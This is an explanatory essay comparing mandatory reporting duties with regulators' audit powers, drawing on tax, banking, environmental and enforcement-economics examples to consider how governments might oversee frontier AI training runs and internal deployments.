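# Mandatory reporting to a central authority, audit powers, and large AI training runs

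## What a reporting duty is and how it differs from audit access

Governments find out what companies are doing mainly by requiring them to report or by sending inspectors. Tax offices, bank supervisors and environmental agencies do both. Lawmakers have recently begun to do the same with companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require such companies to report to a public authority. Reporting takes time and money for both the company and the regulator, so why require it if the regulator may already inspect anything the company does?

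A reporting duty is a legal obligation to send specified information to an authority without waiting for a request. Audit access is a regulator's power to demand records, inspect premises or systems, and question staff. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes an inspection as a visit to a site to gather information on whether it complies with the rules.

Legal scholars often treat reporting duties and audit access together. Van Loo (2019), in *Regulatory Monitors*, a study of nineteen large US federal regulators, uses "monitoring authority" for any power to collect nonpublic information from firms regularly and without suspicion of wrongdoing, whether the firm sends documents or an inspector visits. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, put routine reports, inspections and subpoenas (binding demands for documents or testimony) under one heading.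 That is sensible for most purposes, but seeing what reports add requires separating the two. They differ in who starts the exchange, who chooses the content and when the information arrives.

A tax return is a familiar example of a report. The taxpayer starts the exchange by sending a form before a known deadline. The tax authority wrote the same questions for everyone well in advance, and the taxpayer decides how to sort the year's finances into the boxes.

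In a tax audit, by contrast, the authority asks for the information it wants. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks a return, sometimes at random or by a statistical formula, notifies the taxpayer by mail, and requests specific documents in writing. Examiners can adjust the audit as it proceeds, and may add further years if they find a substantial error. An audit can generally go back three years, and the IRS expects most audits to concern returns filed within the last two, so it asks about events only after they are over.

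The IRS also receives far more reports than it conducts audits, so nearly all of its information about nearly everyone comes from reports. In fiscal year 2025, according to the IRS's *SOI Tax Stats*, the agency processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms and closed 497,621 audits, or roughly one audit for every 545 filings. That ratio is not a true audit rate, because the filings include supplementary forms and the audits mostly concern earlier years. Even among people with incomes of $10 million or more, 6.6% were audited for tax year 2021, according to figures in the IRS's *Compliance presence*.

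Some of those reports come from employers and other third parties, who file forms on the income they have paid out. The IRS matches these forms against taxpayers' own returns. If a taxpayer has not filed a return, the agency can use the forms to identify the person and prepare one itself.

Much of an auditor's work is checking that reports are true and leave out nothing reportable. For example, a US rule reproduced by FindLaw requires self-insurers (firms that carry certain risks themselves instead of buying a policy) to submit reports. The office that receives them may inspect the firms' books to verify the reports, or accept an accountant's report instead. But audit access does not depend on a report. One regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lets the Department of Justice subpoena witnesses and documents "regardless of whether any report has been required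 or filed".

In practice, the line between reporting duties and audits is a little blurred. Under the US chemical weapons regulations, as given in CustomsMobile's *Compliance review*, firms have standing duties to report, declare and notify. The responsible bureau also periodically requests information to check that they have done so, and firms have 30 working days to answer. Van Loo describes a more constant form of oversight, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants and the Federal Reserve keeps examination teams at the largest banks all year round. Inspectors who are always on site may well learn of a problem as fast as they would from a report. Tax audits, and probably most audits, find problems late, but a government can largely remove that delay by paying for permanent inspectors, although they still have to choose where to look.

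### Registration, disclosure, licensing and voluntary sharing

Debates about AI often conflate reporting with related arrangements. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) sort the common proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. Their "registration" covers any requirement to give regulators information about AI systems, so it would include most reporting duties. A narrower definition is more useful because it distinguishes a list of developers from an account of what they are doing.

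Registration, in that narrower sense, puts a firm or product on an official list. New York's AI law requires developers to register, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that this identifies the developers, not the systems they use internally.

A report can stay confidential, unlike public disclosures such as the "system cards" in which AI companies describe a model's abilities and safety tests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests publishing only high-level or redacted summaries and sending the sensitive details privately to regulators and trusted third parties.

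Licensing requires a firm to get permission before it acts. A drug company, for example, must submit its trial data to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and get approval before it can market a new drug. Under a pure reporting duty, the firm can carry on once it has sent the report.

Voluntary sharing is not a legal duty, but it may be rewarded. A rule in Counsel Stack's *Cooperative information sharing* directs the US Department of Transportation to encourage firms to report their own violations in exchange for reduced or waived penalties.

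### Advance notice, periodic reports and incident reports

Reports also differ among themselves, chiefly in what triggers the duty to send one.

Advance notice is a report made before an activity starts. Firms planning certain mergers file premerger reports with the Federal Trade Commission, and Van Loo identifies these reports as a key monitoring program at an agency that has no power to visit premises and does little other monitoring. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists "current and upcoming training runs" among the things developers could describe to governments. Advance notice gives the authority time to prepare or object, but the firm's plans may change after it reports them.

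Periodic reports, such as tax returns, are due on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. Chemical companies must report to the EPA how much they produce of the chemicals on an official inventory, and the agency uses the figures to set priorities, assess new risks and draft regulations, as Coglianese and colleagues describe. California requires AI developers to send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Much of the value of periodic reports comes from comparing this year's figures with last year's and one firm's with another's. A missing report is also informative, provided the authority knows that the firm exists and owed one.

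A firm has to file an incident report only when a specified harmful or dangerous event happens, but then it has to act quickly. Guha and colleagues point to the FDA's system for reporting harmful drug reactions as a precedent for AI. Some schemes also cover near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, and Kolt and colleagues would have developers report these too. Unlike the absence of a tax return, the absence of an incident report is ambiguous, because the firm may have had no incidents, failed to notice one, or noticed one and not reported it.

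### Who receives the reports

A central body is one authority that receives reports from all covered firms, whether or not it also regulates them. The IRS both receives US federal tax returns and audits them, but the two roles can be separated. Guha and colleagues describe an agency that would run an incident reporting system for AI and refer each case to the existing agency with authority over it, or identify a gap if no agency has authority. They favour this partly because many US agencies already regulate AI in their own fields, as the FDA does for medical devices, and a single new regulator would have to take over their powers or coordinate with all of them. Kolt and colleagues are more open to having several recipients, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better placed to receive information in their own domains.

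The choice matters because one part of government often does not know what information another part holds. Coglianese and colleagues recount that when the FDA was building its case that tobacco companies controlled the nicotine in cigarettes, it found evidence at the Patent Office, where the companies had touted their methods in patent applications.

A central body with no power to punish can still be useful if its information leads to a rule change. A rule change here means a new or amended law, regulation, threshold or official standard, not the enforcement of an existing one. A tax inspector can catch a cheat from a single return, but someone has to see how thousands of people use a deduction to notice that it is badly drafted.

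### Training runs, compute and deployment

For AI, the things to report are mostly the making of a model and its use.

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model produces from a given input. The developer sets these numbers by running data through the model, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes the parameters, whether the developer is building a new model from scratch or substantially altering an existing one.

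Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP counts total operations, whereas FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to complete that many.

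Lawmakers decide who has to report by setting a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A frontier developer is roughly a company that trains models at or near the largest scale of its time, though each law defines the term differently.

Deployment means putting a model to use. It is external when customers or the public can use the model, and internal when the model is used inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper stress that an internally deployed model is already performing tasks and generating value, unlike one still being developed. For example, companies use models internally to write software or help design the next model, often with fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems than any customer would get.

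Charnock and colleagues think the usual definition of internal deployment, which covers only systems available exclusively inside the company, is too narrow. A company may sell a model to the public and also use it to generate training data for its successor. They would count every model that does such "privileged" work, released or not. They have a point, because under the usual definition a duty to report internal deployments could lapse on the day the company put the model on sale, even if the model's work inside the company stayed the same.

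Internal deployment is the AI industry's closest equivalent to cash income because, unlike a public release, it leaves almost no traces such as user complaints, press coverage or outside research. A US federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request a company's code, data and model weights, which is about as deep as audit access can go. Kwon and Casper object that the regulators "must already know which companies to investigate". Whether that is a serious gap or one that a competent regulator could close through informal inquiries depends on what reports add to audit access in general. If they do add something, the next question is which AI training runs and deployments firms would have to report, what they would send, when and to whom, and how anyone would check it.

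## Whether reports add anything when regulators can already audit

Most large regulators can already collect firms' records and inspect their premises. Of the nineteen US agencies that Van Loo studied, sixteen can do both, two can collect records but not inspect premises, and only the National Labor Relations Board has no substantial power to monitor firms. A new reporting duty therefore usually adds to audit powers the regulator already has.

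### The case that reports are redundant

A firm writes a report from its own records and chooses what to include, even though it has the most to hide. An auditor can read all of those records, including any the firm left out, so the report contains only information the auditor could see anyway.

Firms leave out things that matter. US law requires chemical companies to give the EPA their scientific studies of toxic substances. When the agency offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had failed to do so, they handed over 11,000 old studies, according to Coglianese and colleagues. They also report that Eli Lilly applied to sell a drug called Oraflex in the United States without disclosing overseas deaths associated with it. The drug reportedly caused about fifty American deaths before the company withdrew it. A regulator will notice if a firm sends nothing, but proving that a plausible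 answer is incomplete is very hard.

A report that looks complete may also be worse than no report, because it gives officials a reason not to inspect. Even accurate reports can pile up without anyone acting on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sent the US government a fast-growing number of reports of suspected mortgage fraud. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counts fraud among many warning signs that the authorities ignored or discounted. An agency with a fixed budget might do better to hire more auditors than to pay people to read reports.

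This argument works as long as the regulator knows whom to audit, has the staff to audit often enough, looks in time and recognises what it sees. The office with access also has to be the office that needs the information, and each firm's records have to make sense without the other firms' records. If all six conditions hold in an industry, a reporting duty is probably not worth the paperwork.

### Finding the firms

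Nuclear power stations are hard to hide, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every one in the United States, so it would learn nothing from a report that a plant exists.

Without a database, inspectors would struggle to find the laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, because these laboratories look much like any others. The US Federal Select Agent Program therefore maintains a national database of organisations that handle certain regulated substances. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how these organisations must disclose which substances they will handle, who has access and what security they have in place, and how inspectors then confirm the answers.

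The largest AI developers are well known, but a regulator may not have heard of a new entrant, and may not know which models exist even at a famous company. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers enter every qualifying model in a government registry before public deployment, partly so that governments can identify the models that a regulation covers. A registry with that deadline would miss models that a company uses only internally, which are the ones a regulator is most likely to need help finding.

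### Looking often enough

According to Van Loo, a bank examiner could once count the cash, add up the deposits, look at a sample of the loans and finish within half a day. A quarterly report would have added little to a quarterly visit like that. Today a team of examiners needs many months to examine a large bank.

Inspectors can closely check only a small part of what more complicated businesses do. Van Loo cites an estimate by federal inspectors that the government closely monitored only 1–2% of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. The estimate dates from 1989 and may not describe today's plants. Suppose inspectors examine a random 2% of activities each year, and one activity has a serious fault. They have a 2% chance of finding it in any one year and about an 18% chance of finding it within ten years. Real inspectors do better because they start with whatever looks most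 dangerous, but they need information to judge what that is.

Auditing a small sample is enough for some purposes. The IRS audits few people, but the prospect of an audit can deter many more from cheating on their taxes. That prospect does not prevent faults that nobody at a plant has noticed.

A report can cover all of a plant's activities, but only as well as the plant's own staff have checked them. US rules on hazardous chemicals, for example, require companies to draw up a risk management plan, inspect their own equipment and regularly submit documentation that lists every incident. Environmental agencies then audit the documentation and can require changes. Van Loo points out that this lets inspectors collect more information in the same time, because the company's compliance staff compile it. The arrangement also suits regulators because they usually have fewer staff for this work than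 the companies they oversee. Van Loo cites a 2014 press report that the US car safety regulator was spending $10 million a year on roughly fifty staff, while General Motors alone had hired 35 safety investigators in a single year.

### Looking in time

A tax audit can come two years late and still work, because the taxpayer can pay what is owed with interest. But an inspector who visits a factory on Tuesday learns little about the pollution it released on Monday night, and cannot undo the release.

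Continuous data largely solves this problem. Van Loo quotes an EPA official who compared the old inspections to a "one-time snapshot" and the new data to a "movie" of the plant's processes. Energy companies and securities firms now send regulators enormous amounts of transaction data every day. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees US securities firms, estimated that the share of its examination hours spent on site had fallen from 32% to 19%.

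Some of this information comes from the government's own equipment, including satellites that track pollution, which is a form of audit access rather than reporting. Sensors work well for physical evidence, but they can't detect a company's plan to begin a training run next month, or its decision to let a new model write code for the next one. An auditor can ask about such plans, but must happen to do so after the company makes them and before it carries them out.

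### Recognising the danger

Food inspectors look for black, yellow and white rots. They can recognise these without the manufacturer's help, so a monthly report about rot would not improve their inspections.

Other inspectors depend heavily on the people they inspect. The national inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which Van Loo quotes, found that offshore inspectors relied on industry representatives to explain the technology. Working without such explanations can be slow. During the FDA's tobacco investigation, its laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters for added nicotine hundreds of times, almost around the clock, and produced nothing useful. Coglianese and colleagues report that the agency learned far more from inside the industry.

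American International Group (AIG), the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008, is a more expensive example. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, in which the seller receives regular payments and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a loan or bond defaults. The contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral, meaning cash or securities held as a guarantee, if the market fell or AIG's credit rating dropped. Both happened in 2008, and AIG could not raise the money.

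The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mainly oversaw savings banks, had examined AIG Financial Products and could read its swap contracts. ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?* quotes C.K. Lee, who ran the responsible team: "We missed the impact". He said officials had regarded the swaps as "fairly benign products".

A report would probably not have helped with AIG if the company had been free to decide what went in it. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn regarding American International Group*, Finn (2010), a regional director at the Office of Thrift Supervision, told a congressional panel that until June 2007 the company's models rated the risk of loss as remote even in the worst case. He stressed that AIG ran out of ready cash, not capital. A report based on those models would have repeated their mistake. A standard form might have done better if it had required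 AIG to state how much collateral it would owe after a downgrade, which was in the billions. But someone would have had to think to ask for that figure. Coglianese and colleagues list this dependence on asking the right questions among the main weaknesses of mandatory reporting. Reports therefore do little to help a regulator that does not understand the industry.

### Getting the information to the right office

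A food inspector who finds contamination can order the plant to stop production at once. A report would add nothing because the inspector already knows about the problem and can act on it.

The Office of Thrift Supervision was AIG's federal supervisor only because AIG owned a savings bank, which had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's $1 trillion. According to Finn, the agency could examine the whole group, and did so every year. In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses at AIG Financial Products, including poor stress testing (working out how a business would fare in bad conditions), and in 2007 it recommended that the company revisit the assumptions in its models. But its legal task was to keep the savings bank safe, and it had no authority to consider what AIG's failure would do to everyone else.

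The regulators that might have taken more interest had less access. State insurance regulators oversaw much of AIG's main business, but the law barred them from regulating its credit default swaps, even though these resembled insurance (Insurance Journal 2011, summarizing the Commission's findings). Regulators in more than a hundred countries each supervised part of the group. From 2006 the Office of Thrift Supervision sensibly brought some of them together for annual meetings, but this did not make any of them a regulator of the swap market.

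Finn was defending an agency that had just presided over a disaster, so he had reason to emphasize the limits of its mandate. The Commission saw AIG's choice of a weak supervisor as one cause of the failure, and concluded that regulators in general had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. Both accounts can be right, because the agency could have pressed AIG harder with the powers it had, and the people responsible for the wider economy still had no routine way to learn what the agency knew.

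Information can also get stuck inside a single agency. Van Loo writes that inspectors learn a great deal from firms' explanations but write reports about violations, so most of what they learn goes no further. Passing on everything they see would be impractical and sometimes illegal. The scientists who help write the rules may therefore know much less about new technology than inspectors in the same agency. As an example of rule writers falling behind on AI, Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. A standard report can go to several offices at once, as long as the law allows them to share it.

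### Adding up many firms' records

Sometimes a regulator needs only one firm's records. In the 1970s the US car safety regulator struggled to write a standard for tyres, and succeeded only after one manufacturer, Uniroyal, submitted its own proposal for rating treadwear, traction and resistance to blowouts. An auditor who found the same material in Uniroyal's files could have learned just as much, without a report from every tyre company.

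In the swap market, auditing banks one at a time could miss risks that they shared. Suppose that Bank A has promised to cover $5 billion of Bank B's losses, and has bought matching cover from Company C. An auditor at Bank A sees that the two contracts cancel out, and an auditor at Bank B sees a well-insured bank. But if Company C fails, Bank A is left with a $5 billion obligation that it may be unable to meet, and Bank B may lose its protection because of a company it has never dealt with. If twenty other banks have also bought cover from Company C, they could all be in trouble on the same day. Nobody can foresee this without comparing the banks' contracts.

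AIG is only a partial example of what reports can add to audits, although people often cite it. By December 2005, AIG Financial Products had $80 billion in swap obligations and commitments, and anyone examining AIG could have found that total in its books. The books could not show which of its customers would survive if AIG did not pay, because that depended on all the customers' contracts with other firms.

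The investment bank Lehman Brothers is a clearer case. A month before Lehman collapsed in September 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives (contracts, including swaps, whose value depends on something else, such as a loan or a price) had created. The Commission found that policymakers believed the financial system had spread its risks widely when it had concentrated them. Millions of contracts between major firms were "unseen and unknown", which added to the panic and helped push the government into rescues.

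In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which requires firms to report their swaps to swap data repositories, central databases that regulators can consult. Finn had asked for something broader, a single regulator that would monitor data across banking, securities and insurance. If both sides of every trade were recorded in one place, and everyone used the same names for the same companies, an analyst could trace the chain from Bank B to Company C in an afternoon.

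The Commission published its findings in January 2011, before the new repositories had a track record. The events of 2008 are therefore good evidence that regulators needed such data, but not that the data would have prevented the crisis. A repository would have shown officials who was relying on AIG, but it would not have made the Office of Thrift Supervision understand the collateral terms or given anyone the courage to act.

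The comparison with swaps applies only partly to AI. Whether a model is dangerous doesn't depend on what other companies are doing, and an auditor can study it on its own. But regulators need every company's records to answer other questions, such as how fast the largest training runs are growing or whether several companies have had the same kind of near miss.

### Why a friendly phone call is not enough

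A regulator that lacks information may be able to get it by asking firms, without a new law. Coglianese and colleagues study this option in detail, using a simple game between two firms that both have information the regulator wants.

In their example, each firm gets a payoff of 10 if both stay silent. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both talk, each gets 6. A firm that expects its rival to stay silent does best by staying silent too, because 10 is more than 8, so the regulator learns nothing.

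Suppose that new regulation would hurt one firm less than its rival, so that it would get 11 by talking alone. This firm will talk whatever the other does. The other firm's payoffs also change a little. Expecting its rival to talk, it does better by talking too, because that brings it 4 instead of 0. A clever regulator therefore looks for the firm that has something to gain. In the 1970s, most makers of aerosol sprays opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellants that damage the ozone layer. But S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them, which showed the government that a ban was feasible. The company had developed a water-based alternative twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its aerosols.

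Firms that talk to regulators may face retaliation from other companies. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that other companies took it personally after his firm cooperated with regulators. Some refused to support the firm on unrelated issues, and competitors occasionally tried to delay its new construction.

A reporting duty that applies to every company removes much of this problem, since no company can accuse another of disloyalty for filing a report that all of them must file. It also gives the regulator a more representative picture, because companies that volunteer information tend to have good news or want their competitors regulated.

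Compulsion can sour relations with people whose explanations the regulator needs. Coglianese and colleagues advise agencies to look for willing sources first if they have time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to take enforcement lawyers to routine examinations. Its ombudsman warned that their presence was a barrier to free exchange, and the bureau later ended the practice. Looking for willing sources first makes sense for an agency investigating a single problem, but it is less helpful for one that has to watch an industry for years, because a company will talk voluntarily only as long as it suits the company. A routine form sent to every firm should also cause less offence than a subpoena sent to one.

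### What firms learn about themselves

Often neither the firm nor the regulator knows the answer, although the argument so far has assumed that only the firm does.

The Commission found that AIG's senior managers did not know the terms and risks of the company's swaps. The chief executive of Citigroup testified that an enormous holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Merrill Lynch's top managers learned how much supposedly safe mortgage debt the firm held only when it caused unexpected losses. An auditor with unlimited access to the executives' offices would have found mainly that no one there had examined these positions.

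For a firm, "ignorance is a virtue", as Coglianese and colleagues put it, if knowledge would bring pressure to make expensive changes. An auditor can demand any record that exists, but there may be no record of something the firm never measured. A reporting duty can make ignorance harder to maintain. If the firm must report a figure, somebody there has to work it out. If the law also requires a senior executive to sign the report, as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives to certify certain company filings, that executive has a personal reason to ask where the figure came from.

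Whether this works depends on how the duty is worded. The chemical law that produced the 11,000 missing studies requires companies to submit studies they have conducted, so a company that fears a bad result can comply by not conducting the study. The same law's requirement to report production levels is harder to avoid, because every manufacturer produces some quantity and has to state it.

The AI registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would consist mainly of information that developers already have, to keep extra work to a minimum. That keeps costs down and makes the proposal easier to pass. But it also means the registry would produce little new information, because a developer that has never tested a model for some dangerous ability would have nothing to enter. Requiring the test would be more useful but more expensive. Even then, a company can run a test badly and report the result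 in good faith, much as AIG could have done with its financial models.

### Why not send the same request every quarter?

A sceptic could still reply that if regular information from every firm is useful, a regulator with audit access can demand it without involving the legislature. It can write to each company asking for the same figures every three months until further notice. Each company would then have to measure whatever the regulator asked about, and the regulator could compare the answers.

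This reply is quite strong in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency with the relevant power may demand information out of mere "official curiosity", as long as the subject falls within its authority. Courts have upheld requests for "all papers" on a topic. If a regulator knows every firm it needs to hear from, has the power to make recurring demands and actually makes them, it has in effect created a reporting duty.

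Frontier AI is close to the ideal case, because there are few developers at the largest scale and most of them are well known. Having so few developers also reduces an agency's paperwork. Coglianese and colleagues write that, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to more than ten individuals or companies. An agency could send a letter to five AI developers without that approval.

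A regulator cannot demand information from a company it does not know exists. Its powers may also be limited. The Office of Thrift Supervision had to rely first on other regulators for information about AIG's insurance companies, and could go to those companies directly only for certain purposes. A firm can also delay answering a demand for a long time by challenging it through several stages of review. It can challenge a statutory duty to report too, but it would have to contest a rule that applies to the whole industry rather than one official's letter.

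An agency can also easily stop sending letters. Van Loo warns that presidents, interest groups and agency heads can expand or dismantle monitoring with little public notice, because most monitoring happens out of sight. This is one reason it is good that Congress has set minimum inspection frequencies by law for food manufacturers and oil producers. A reporting duty set by statute also stays in force, at least formally, when the agency head changes.

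One advantage of a letter is that the regulator can change the questions next quarter. Under the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations, a US regulation took more than 800 days on average from its appearance on an agency's published agenda to final adoption. An AI company could train and replace several models in that time. Legislators could get most of the benefits of both approaches by putting the duty to report in the statute and letting the regulator revise the questions by letter.

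## How penalties and audits make firms report

A law can require every firm to report, but a firm with something to hide may decide not to, because a report might bring a fine and silence might go unpunished. Economists have worked out when a firm that cares only about money will report anyway.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts from a standard model in which the authority catches only some offenders and sets the fine high enough to make up for those it misses. If the authority investigates each firm with probability p and charges a fine f for a violation, a firm that keeps quiet about one will pay p × f on average. Kaplow and Shavell then let the firm confess before any investigation and pay a smaller penalty. The firm will confess if that penalty is no more than p × f.

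### A worked example

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 firms in an industry have broken a rule. The authority investigates a random 20% of the firms, at a cost of $10,000 each, and fines each violator it finds $50,000. A violator that doesn't report itself pays an average of 0.2 × $50,000, or $10,000.

Now the authority offers to charge $10,000 to any firm that reports its own violation. Violators no longer gain by keeping quiet, and lowering the penalty to $9,999 would give any undecided firm a reason to report. All 100 report. Breaking the rule costs as much on average as it did before, so firms are no more tempted to break it. The authority still collects $1 million, as 100 payments of $10,000 instead of 20 fines of $50,000.

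The authority doesn't need to investigate the 100 firms that confessed, so it avoids 20 investigations at $10,000 each and saves $200,000. Violators that dislike risk are also better off, because they pay $10,000 for sure instead of facing a one-in-five chance of paying $50,000. But the authority still has to investigate 20% of the 900 firms that reported nothing, which costs $1.8 million, down from $2 million. Confessions save little in an industry where most firms obey the rules, because auditors still spend most of their time on innocent firms.

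If the authority investigates only 10% of firms, a violator that keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of $5,000, so none will pay $10,000 to confess. The authority can get violators to report again by cutting the penalty for reported violations to $5,000, but that halves the expected penalty for breaking the rule. If the authority stops investigating altogether, p is zero and violators that keep quiet pay nothing, so no firm in the model will pay any penalty to report. If the authority then removes the penalty for reported violations, it has in effect abolished the rule.

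Reports and audits therefore make each other more useful. The chance of an audit gives violators a reason to report, and their reports leave auditors with fewer firms to check. If a legislature abolished audits to pay for a new reporting duty, firms would probably not report.

Kaplow and Shavell find that the best audit rate may be higher or lower with self-reporting than without it. With self-reporting, raising the rate costs less because auditors check only firms that have not confessed. But a higher rate also deters more violations, and every firm that decides to obey the rule joins the group that auditors have to check.

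Some kinds of enforcement cost about the same no matter how many violators report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of police officers watching a road for speeding. Even if some drivers said in advance that they would speed, the police would need about as many officers to deter the others. The same probably applies to resident inspectors at nuclear plants, who have to be there whether or not the plants report violations.

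### Why firms that report should pay less

A firm that confesses gives up its chance of escaping punishment, so the penalty has to fall by enough to make up for that. In the example, a violator has an 80% chance of escaping, so the discount has to be 80%. A 20% discount would work only if the authority caught at least 80% of violators. Kaplow and Shavell think the discounts authorities offer in practice are often too small.

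The right discount also depends on when the firm confesses. It should be large if nobody suspects the firm yet, and small if investigators already have most of the evidence, because by then the firm has little chance of escaping punishment.

Lower penalties can also lead to faster repairs. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a factory's pollution-control machine sometimes comes unplugged. A firm that reports this must plug it back in. If the fine for reported pollution is too high, firms keep quiet and leave the machine off, so a higher fine can increase pollution. Heyes makes a similar argument about oil tankers. A captain who faces a ruinous penalty for a spill may say nothing and hope nobody traces it, which delays the clean-up.

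In the worked example, leniency doesn't reward breaking the law, because a violator pays $10,000 on average with or without the discount. Leniency weakens deterrence only if the authority charges reporting firms less than they would have expected to pay by keeping quiet.

### Choosing whom to audit

An authority can also use what a firm reports to decide whether to audit it. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies people who alone know how much they have, unless someone pays to verify it, and uses this problem to help explain why so many loans are simple debts. Suppose a shopkeeper owes a lender $100,000 out of the year's earnings. If she pays in full, the lender has no reason to look at her books. If she says the shop earned only $60,000 and hands that over, the lender should check, because otherwise every shopkeeper would claim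 a bad year.

Unlike a lender, a regulator should be more suspicious of good news than bad. Kaplow and Shavell extend their model to violations of differing seriousness and find that the authority should most often audit firms that report no violation. It should audit firms that admit to a minor violation less often, but still sometimes, because they may be hiding a worse one. It should never audit firms that admit to the most serious violation.

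Suppose that the maximum fine is still $50,000, and that a firm pays $10,000 for reporting a serious violation and $4,000 for a minor one. Kaplow and Shavell's formula for the chance of an audit is

(highest reporting penalty − penalty for this report) ÷ (maximum fine − penalty for this report).

The authority should therefore audit 20% of the firms that report nothing ($10,000 ÷ $50,000) and about 13% of those that report a minor violation ($6,000 ÷ $46,000). A serious violator that admits only to a minor violation pays $4,000 at once and has about a 13% chance of paying another $46,000. Its average payment is about $10,000, so it gains nothing by lying.

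Real regulators may want to inspect a firm that has reported its own violation, to check that it has fixed the problem. But if they inspect mainly the firms that report violations, other firms will learn not to report theirs. For AI, a natural candidate for an audit would be a firm that says its largest training run fell just short of the compute threshold.

### When audits make mistakes and penalties cost money

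In the example, investigators always find the truth. If they miss a quarter of the violations at the firms they investigate, a violator that doesn't report faces an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.75 × $50,000, or $7,500. To keep violators reporting, the authority must then either cut the penalty for reported violations to $7,500 or investigate about 27% of firms instead of 20%.

Audits can miss far more than that. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that only 3% of the sites officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were. Firms can also make inspection harder by building clean but useless parts of a plant for inspectors to look at, or by buying more land so that remote sensors have to operate from further away. Heyes therefore favours less frequent but more thorough inspections.

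Auditors may also accuse innocent firms. Kaplow and Shavell point out that in their model every firm punished for hiding a violation is innocent, because all the guilty ones have already confessed. In reality some guilty firms keep quiet, so some of the firms punished would be guilty. The risk of punishing innocent firms is still a good reason not to threaten ruinous fines based on an unreliable audit.

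Self-reporting is more valuable compared with audits alone when auditors make mistakes. An authority with unreliable auditors needs more audits to deter the same number of violations, so it avoids more auditing each time a firm reports its own violation.

Penalties also cost money to impose. Heyes summarises a 1993 model by the economist Arun Malik that includes this cost along with the cost of audits, and in which pollution depends partly on luck and audits are sometimes wrong. Malik found that a reporting duty lets the authority audit firms less often but requires it to punish them more often. In the worked example, the authority penalised 20 firms without self-reporting and 100 with it. If each penalty costs $3,000 to impose, the 80 extra penalties cost $240,000, more than the $200,000 saved on investigations. The authority would do better without the reports whenever a penalty costs more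 than $2,500 to impose.

Whether society gains overall therefore depends on the costs of audits and penalties, the accuracy of the audits, and how much the authority wants firms to do to prevent pollution. Malik's objection is weaker if firms that confess also pay promptly, because a penalty a firm volunteers to pay should be much cheaper to collect than one it fights. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, as saying that firms and others contested four out of five of his decisions in court.

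### Fines that are too small for the harm

A fine larger than a firm's assets deters the firm no more than the loss of those assets would. If a violator has only $20,000, a 20% chance of losing everything costs it $4,000 on average, so it will not report itself and pay a $10,000 penalty. The authority would have to investigate at least half of all such firms to make reporting worthwhile for them.

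Some large US companies have put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets, according to research that Heyes cites. An AI company could do the same with a training run unless the law made the parent company liable. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the threat of prison can help when violators can't afford a large enough fine. In their basic model, the threat makes every violator confess, so the authority never has to imprison anyone for failing to report.

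Small fines can work better than the simple model predicts. Heyes cites figures for Connecticut, where environmental officials knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed only 21 penalties, averaging $221. That is less than $6 per known violation, yet US firms appear to comply with environmental rules most of the time. One explanation is that an agency may forgive a firm's first violation but impose the maximum penalty for the next one, so the firm has to comply until the agency trusts it again. This approach could work well for frontier AI developers, since a regulator would deal with each one repeatedly.

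But it would not solve the problem of harms larger than any fine a company could pay. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the maximum fine is at least as large as the harm. If an accident could do $100 billion of damage and the company responsible is worth $10 billion, even a fine that is certain to be imposed would make the company bear only a tenth of the cost. In their model, a firm may also go ahead with a harmful act if it values the act at more than the penalty. That is reasonable for a minor discharge but not for a serious risk of mass death.

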